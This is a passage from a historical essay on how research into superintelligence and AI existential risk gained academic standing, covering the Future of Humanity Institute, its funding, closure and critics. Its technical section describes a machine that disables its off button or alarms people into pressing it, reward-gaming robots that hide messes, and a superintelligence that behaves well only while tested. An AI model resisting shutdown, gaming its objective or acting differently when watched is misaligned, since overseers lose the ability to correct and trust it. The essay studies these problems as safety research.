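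Two other universities set up centres that studied AI's long-term effects, among other subjects. At Cambridge, Martin Rees, once a harsh critic of the singularity, had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. Cambridge added the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in 2016, with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a charity that supports research of all kinds. That year Russell also opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had already made AI risk a priority. Russell's centre relied more on sympathetic funders, but it probably did more for the subject's reputation among AI researchers, because the co-author of their standard textbook was now devoting his career to it.

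### Technical papers and systems that could be tested

Even with funding, researchers could answer the complaint that AI safety had no real science in it only by stating problems precisely enough for others to solve them or prove them insoluble. Nate Soares of MIRI and colleagues, including Yudkowsky and FHI's Stuart Armstrong, made one early attempt, which dealt with a machine that has an off button. As Burden and colleagues summarise the result, no simple choice of how much the machine values being switched off makes it behave well.

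Suppose that finishing its task safely is worth 10 to the machine. If being switched off is worth 0, it has a reason to disable the button. If being switched off is worth 20, it has a reason to alarm people until they press it. The obvious compromise is to make both worth 10. Now give the machine a reckless plan that has an even chance of being worth 18 or 0. The plan is worth only 9 on average, so without a button the machine would reject it. With the button, it can make sure that people switch it off whenever the plan goes wrong:

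½ × 18 + ½ × 10 = 14

This is better than 10, so the off button has made the machine more reckless. The argument is clear and anyone can check it, but it describes an ideal agent that calculates perfectly, and no such agent existed to experiment on.

In 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, who had signed the open letter, studied the same problem in learning programs that researchers already used. Their example was a robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch them from outside. When it rains, a person stops the robot and carries it in. The worry is that it will learn to avoid going out, because its trips are so often cut short. Programs of this type estimate the value Q of each action *a* in each situation *s*, and after every step they move the estimate towards a target. Two standard methods use slightly different targets, where r is the reward just received, γ is the weight given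 to the future, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action:

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa updates its estimates using the action that came next, even if a person forced it, so interruptions lower its estimate of the value of going outside. Q-learning uses the best action available, whether or not the robot got to take it. Armstrong and Orseau proved that interruptions therefore do not bias Q-learning in this way, and that a small change to Sarsa gives it the same property. This was a modest result about simple programs, but other researchers could test it and use it to choose between methods.

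That June, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out a programme of such work. Using the example of a cleaning robot, they asked how to stop it from knocking over a vase that nobody had told it to protect, or from covering up a mess so that it no longer sees one. They also asked how it could learn from limited human supervision, explore without doing damage, and cope with surroundings unlike those it was trained in. They proposed experiments for each problem. They mentioned Bostrom's concerns but thought it more productive to discuss accidents in terms of existing machine learning methods.

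Several of these problems had appeared earlier in other forms. The robot that hides the mess has the same flaw as Hibbard's machine with its tiny smiling faces, and the one that fails in new surroundings resembles the network that had learned to recognise cloudy days. A student could now work on these problems without having an opinion on an intelligence explosion, and publish the results at an ordinary AI conference. Ough says that FHI's researchers were among the first to do such experiments.

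Burden and colleagues credit both Bostrom's book and the success of deep learning with drawing people and money into the field after 2014. Deep learning also gave researchers systems to experiment on. The drawback was that failures such as a cleaning robot hiding a mess involve a machine that does not recognize it is being tested, whereas the machine that most worried Bostrom would recognize the test and behave well until it was over.

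## Whether the standing lasted, 2017–2026

After 2016, FHI no longer had to look for grants on related subjects. Open Philanthropy, which provided most of the funding for Russell's centre at Berkeley, gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017. In October 2018, Open Philanthropy and its partner Good Ventures promised up to £13.3 million more, which the Oxford Martin School described as the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The donors committed £6 million immediately and earmarked further money for recruiting staff. The gift funded work on AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity, as well as a programme for young researchers and up to eight graduate students.

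Just before the pandemic FHI had about 40 staff, up from a director and three salaried researchers in its early years. Sandberg remembers desks crammed into every possible space and meetings with standing room only. Allan Dafoe, who with Russell had replied to Etzioni in 2016, led the largest team, which studied the governance of AI. Oxford had never had more paid posts for work on AI's long-term risks.

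### How the institute closed

In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising money. FHI negotiated occasional exceptions, but its researchers were on short contracts, and it could not replace most of those who left. It left a large part of the £13.3 million unspent. In 2021 the governance team left the university to escape the faculty's rules and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. The faculty announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on April 16, 2024.

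Sandberg blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". After a funder and the university had both approved one small grant, FHI's staff had to read and write 308 emails before they could use the money. They jokingly made that amount of work a unit, "the Oxford". Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that a donor offered to fund a worldwide expansion of an FHI project, led by Jan Kulveit, that forecast the spread of Covid-19. The university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, so the expansion never happened.

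Oxford has said very little about the closure. In its statement, it recognised FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field" and said that researchers elsewhere in the university were likely to continue the work. The only reason it gave was a review of the best structures for research. Bostrom told Ough that the university had explained to him that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

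Some former staff partly blame FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once its administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Most of the offences were small. Staff travelled without risk assessments, and once forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a guest, so the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. FHI made a larger mistake when it asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which Oxford resented. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned with a letter saying that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter eventually reached the faculty. Sandberg concedes that FHI put too little effort into university politics and handled its growth poorly.

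Two scandals followed. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire, had been planning to give large sums to work on humanity's long-term future, and FHI staff were among those who travelled to the Bahamas that summer. His business collapsed in late 2022, after swindling millions of people. In January 2023, Bostrom learned that the writer Émile Torres had found an email Bostrom had sent to the Extropians list in 1996, when he was 23. In it he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people, said he thought this was true, and used a racial slur to describe how others would hear the claim. Bostrom published the email himself, with an apology in which he called it disgusting. He said only that whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups was not his field. Some of his colleagues disapproved of the apology too. The university suspended him while it investigated.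 In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

The freeze began about two years before either scandal, so neither could have caused it, though both may have made the faculty less willing to rescue FHI in 2023. Bostrom says he asked whether the email had influenced the closure and was told it had not, and Oxford has not contradicted him. But the evidence about the faculty's motives is lopsided. Most of the people Ough quotes worked at FHI, the faculty's chair declined to be interviewed, and the magazine that published the article receives money from Open Philanthropy.

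### A verdict on the subject or on the institute?

Oxford still let its academics work on these questions. Toby Ord moved to the Oxford Martin School to study AI governance. The Global Priorities Institute, which had published Thorstad's working paper against the singularity, belonged to the same faculty as FHI and was still open when Ough wrote. Like FHI, it studied large questions about the future, but Ough calls it less zany and "more academically legible".

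That last difference suggests that the faculty's objection was partly intellectual. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, said that philosophers valued widely cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". By its last years, FHI employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. An academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers did not think much of FHI, though this is second-hand.

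The most plausible reading is that the faculty thought FHI was a poor fit for a philosophy department and not worth the trouble of running. That is a much narrower judgement than saying nobody should study superintelligence. Outside money gave FHI little protection, because donors could offer to pay for posts but only the university could create them.

### Attacks on the community

From 2017, many critics of superintelligence research asked who was making its arguments and what they stood to gain, whereas most earlier critics had disputed the arguments themselves. In the journal *First Monday*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) coined the acronym TESCREAL for a "bundle" of transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruists try to calculate how to do the most good, and longtermists regard protecting the long-run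 future as a key moral priority. Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say the same racism, sexism and ableism remain widespread among its supporters, and that these supporters use the language of safety to evade accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols.

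Some evidence supports the history. Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky were all Extropians, FHI began with work on human enhancement, and Bostrom's email went to the Extropians' list. Replying in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan calls the beliefs in the bundle "loosely connected" and asks whether the label tells us anything. A more basic problem is that an idea's origin does not determine whether it is true. Good made the central argument in 1965, before most of these movements existed, and Thorstad's main objections to it concern rates of growth rather than who believes it. The advice about defined tasks holds up better, because even someone who fears superintelligence could accept it.

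The most useful study of the community describes how it works. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues traced how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety came together in one community, and identified four ways in which it spreads its ideas:

- online community-building, through careers advice and web forums
- forecasts of AI progress
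- research papers
- prize competitions

Of these, only research papers are a normal route to standing in an academic discipline. The others help explain how the field grew so quickly with so few university departments behind it. But physicists and economists also have forums, patrons and prizes, and Ahmed and colleagues did not examine other communities in depth, so their study cannot show how unusual this community is.

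Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, AI safety researchers escaped academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Other scholars doubt that academic computer science is any more independent of industry. Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited an issue of *First Monday* on AI and power. They argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. If both complaints are right, moving the subject back into computer science departments would not by itself free it from industry influence.

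### Is the subject a distraction?

Critics also complain that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette companies whose executives met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies avoid regulation by pointing to imaginary future dangers. His evidence is that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 but did not observe it. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) similarly accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

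Companies may well exploit the fear, but they did not invent it, since Good, Chalmers and Bostrom made their arguments long before anyone sold a language model. An executive's motive for repeating an argument also does not affect whether it is true. Kayser-Bril himself thinks the executives more likely noticed a useful story than secretly agreed on one.

Whether the story distracts people is an empirical question. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, points out that the two fields might compete for a fixed amount of attention, or that alarm about one might bring more attention to both. He cites two preliminary studies. In the first, several measures of support for AI ethics rose substantially over the rest of 2023 after warnings about extinction filled the news that spring. In the second, an experiment, people who had first read about the dangers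 of advanced AI were more willing to support work on problems such as bias. The first study can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT, which made every question about AI more prominent. Häggström, who says his sympathies are with AI safety, calls neither study conclusive. They are still better evidence than the critics have offered for a distraction effect.

In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) makes a stronger criticism of Bostrom's concept of existential risk. Because the concept includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential, a society that became fair and sustainable but never developed much more technology would count as a catastrophe, in the same class as nuclear holocaust. Many people would reject that classification but could still worry about extinction, which is a disaster on almost any view. Grba also complains, wrongly, that Bostrom never explains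 how a superintelligence would emerge; Bostrom's *Superintelligence* devotes a chapter to five possible paths.

### Why did the subject gain standing?

Critics who think the arguments are weak have to explain why so many people accepted them, so their accounts are partly explanations of the subject's success. They usually cite money or prestige. Scholars who think the arguments are strong can explain the acceptance by that strength, but they still have to explain why it took so long.

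Some of the best evidence for the arguments comes from people who had little to gain from them. Chalmers risked some of his reputation by taking up the subject, and Thorn, who was outside Bostrom's circle, reviewed Bostrom's book favourably. Häggström says that Bostrom's and Omohundro's theory of machine goals has withstood scrutiny for more than a decade. In 2021, for example, he defended the orthogonality thesis against criticism by Michael Cannon and Vincent Müller, who had organised FHI's AI conferences. But Thorstad's objections to instrumental convergence have damaged the theory more than Häggström allows.

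This explanation has trouble accounting for the delay. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the worry to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines would come closer to dominating people as they became more efficient. Good described the intelligence explosion five years later. If the arguments had been enough, more than a few philosophers would have been discussing them before 2010.

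The delay was partly due to funding, because nobody could work full-time on superintelligence without a salary. The table shows FHI's main sources of income, according to Sandberg.

| Source | Period or year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, first grants | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Oxford Martin School, future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
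| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| Future of Life Institute grants | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | After *Superintelligence* | €2 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | 2018 | Up to £13.3 million |

The last gift was worth more than three times the first four rows combined. But it came four years after *Superintelligence*, so large donations resulted from the book's success and could only have contributed to the field's standing afterwards. Amlin's money paid for research on whether insurers who rely on the same catastrophe models might all fail together, not for work on AI. James Martin's original gift is a more plausible cause, since it paid for the posts of the researchers who did the early work, although he gave it for the study of the century's problems in general.

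Oxford's prestige may have been essential to the subject in 2008 but almost irrelevant by 2024. Yudkowsky's ideas had circulated on mailing lists for years before Oxford University Press published them, and even a hostile reader like Geist credited Bostrom with bringing them into the mainstream. Ough thinks that a paper Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote together symbolised the entry of Yudkowsky's ideas into academia. FHI's staff valued Oxford's name so highly that they explored moving to the Faculty of Physics and were reluctant to leave the university, even while the freeze was shrinking their institute. The institute's closure in April 2024 was a rough test of whether the subject still depended on Oxford. If it had, it should have lost ground afterwards, and there is no sign that it did.

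Celebrity is the weakest explanation for the field's academic standing. The best evidence for it is the $10 million that Musk gave after praising Bostrom's book, but by then Oxford had published two books on the subject and 26 commentators had debated Chalmers. Fame also had a drawback, since critics later used Musk's enthusiasm against FHI, according to Ough.

Deep learning had the most influence on the field's standing after 2017. Häggström recalls that as late as 2020 and 2021, people who studied the question usually expected the decisive breakthrough in AI to take decades, but by 2024 many expected it within ten years. A danger is much harder to dismiss when it might arrive during one's own career. Language models also gave ordinary AI researchers a practical reason to study how to make a machine do what people want, whether or not those researchers feared extinction.

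This explanation has two gaps. Deep learning did not take off until 2012, so it can't explain FHI's founding, the 2008 volume or Chalmers's article. People can also draw different conclusions from progress in AI, and some scholars who expect rapid progress still reject superintelligence as a way of thinking about the future.

### What the counts can test

Yearly publication counts would help to separate these explanations. A rise starting in 2005 would point to FHI and its funders, one starting in 2014 to the book and its famous readers, and one starting in 2022 to language models. The available count, by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) in *AI going rogue?*, is a single total. On September 27, 2024, they searched two large academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for work that linked AI to existential or catastrophic risk, human extinction or loss of control. They found 233 records,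 including 45 duplicates. They kept 110 of the remaining 188 after reading the abstracts, and 81 after reading the full papers.

Eighty-one peer-reviewed papers is a small literature for a subject that presidents and parliaments had already taken up. Bareis and colleagues note an earlier finding that blogs, books and commentaries dominated the debate. But their search probably missed many relevant papers. It did not use the terms "superintelligence" or "singularity", and a paper on stopping a robot from disabling its off switch need not mention extinction. The total therefore counts papers that explicitly discuss existential risk from AI, and the literature on technical safety is likely to be much larger.

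Bareis and colleagues are harsh about the quality of the 81 papers. They say many give probabilities or dates for events that nobody can reliably predict, which makes speculation look precise. Almost none discuss the chips, power, investment and political conditions that any future AI would depend on. This is a fair criticism of forecasts that treat a machine's intelligence as if it grew by itself. The main exception they name among the 81 is Thorstad's paper attacking the singularity. They also say the subject is most popular in the natural sciences, which is surprising because several of the papers they discuss at length are by philosophers.

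Government documents are a cruder test of timing. According to Kayser-Bril, an American document from 2016 and a European one from 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, spoke to the European Parliament about the risk of extinction from AI. This was ten months after the release of ChatGPT and nine years after the publication of *Superintelligence*. Officials may have considered a risk without listing it, and two documents are a small sample, but language models would explain the timing much better than Bostrom's book or Musk's praise would.

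### The subject in late 2026

By 2026 philosophers could publish on superintelligence without first having to defend the topic. Thorstad's article appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, and his critics answered him on the details of economic growth. Philosophers had also begun to argue about the boundaries of AI safety, a modest sign that the field had gained standing. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simple definition that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. That definition would include work on biased software as well as on extinction. They find it in tension with how researchers and organisations in the field talk about AI safety.

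Some practical results of superintelligence research have become routine in machine learning. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, who had both spent time at FHI, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Ough writes that every major language model now relies on it. Developers use the method because it makes their products more useful, so its spread is not evidence that they accept Bostrom's argument. Other researchers still resist the whole framework. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists scholars who dispute the scientific standing of claims about artificial general intelligence, and others who question the ideas of intelligence and generality that those claims depend on.

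Public warnings have come from much more senior people than before. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) notes that the three most cited living AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, all signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Global Catastrophic Risks* had listed AI with the same two dangers in 2008, when hardly any AI researcher would have done so. The signatures do not show agreement with everything in *The Problem*, where members of Yudkowsky's institute argue that human extinction is the expected result of building superintelligence with present methods.

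In 2026, employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories when it appeared on July 28 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The signatories write that companies may be close to automating AI research and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They add that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing this work.

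This is close to Good's 1965 argument, combined with Vinge's point about competition. The 2015 open letter had avoided both. But the new statement does not use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction", and its signatories ask for the means to slow down without saying that anyone should do so yet. They chose to sign and are a small fraction of these companies' employees, so their number is weak evidence of what the typical employee thinks. The statement shows that the subject matters to people at the front of AI research, but it is indirect evidence of academic standing because most of them no longer work at universities.

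Two months later the argument became a public row. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic on September 8, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Franzen is more afraid of people who use AI to oppress and kill others. His column appeared in a technology news outlet, and its headline was written for readers who had heard the argument that AI could cause extinction and might need reassurance.

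Some opposition now comes from scholars who expect AI to change the world but think superintelligence is the wrong way to understand how. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species, and they cite Bostrom as a source of the view they reject. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) add that both the heads of AI companies and some of their strongest critics assume a superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. AI might discover drugs quickly, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. The three scholars would study whether drug testing can be made faster and more efficient, and they want society to become more resilient, so that it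 depends less on every AI system behaving well.

Their argument is convincing about benefits that people have to approve, pay for and adopt. It is less reassuring about Bostrom's worry, a machine that acts against its makers, because such a machine would not wait for a regulator's approval. Slow institutions would reduce that danger only if the machine needed them.

Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless take the intelligence explosion seriously enough to look for early signs of it. They argue that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved rapidly, and that its performance on open-ended work lags far behind. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the results. They plan to repeat the test regularly as the models improve, which would provide measurements, unavailable in 1965, that could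 count for or against Good's claim.
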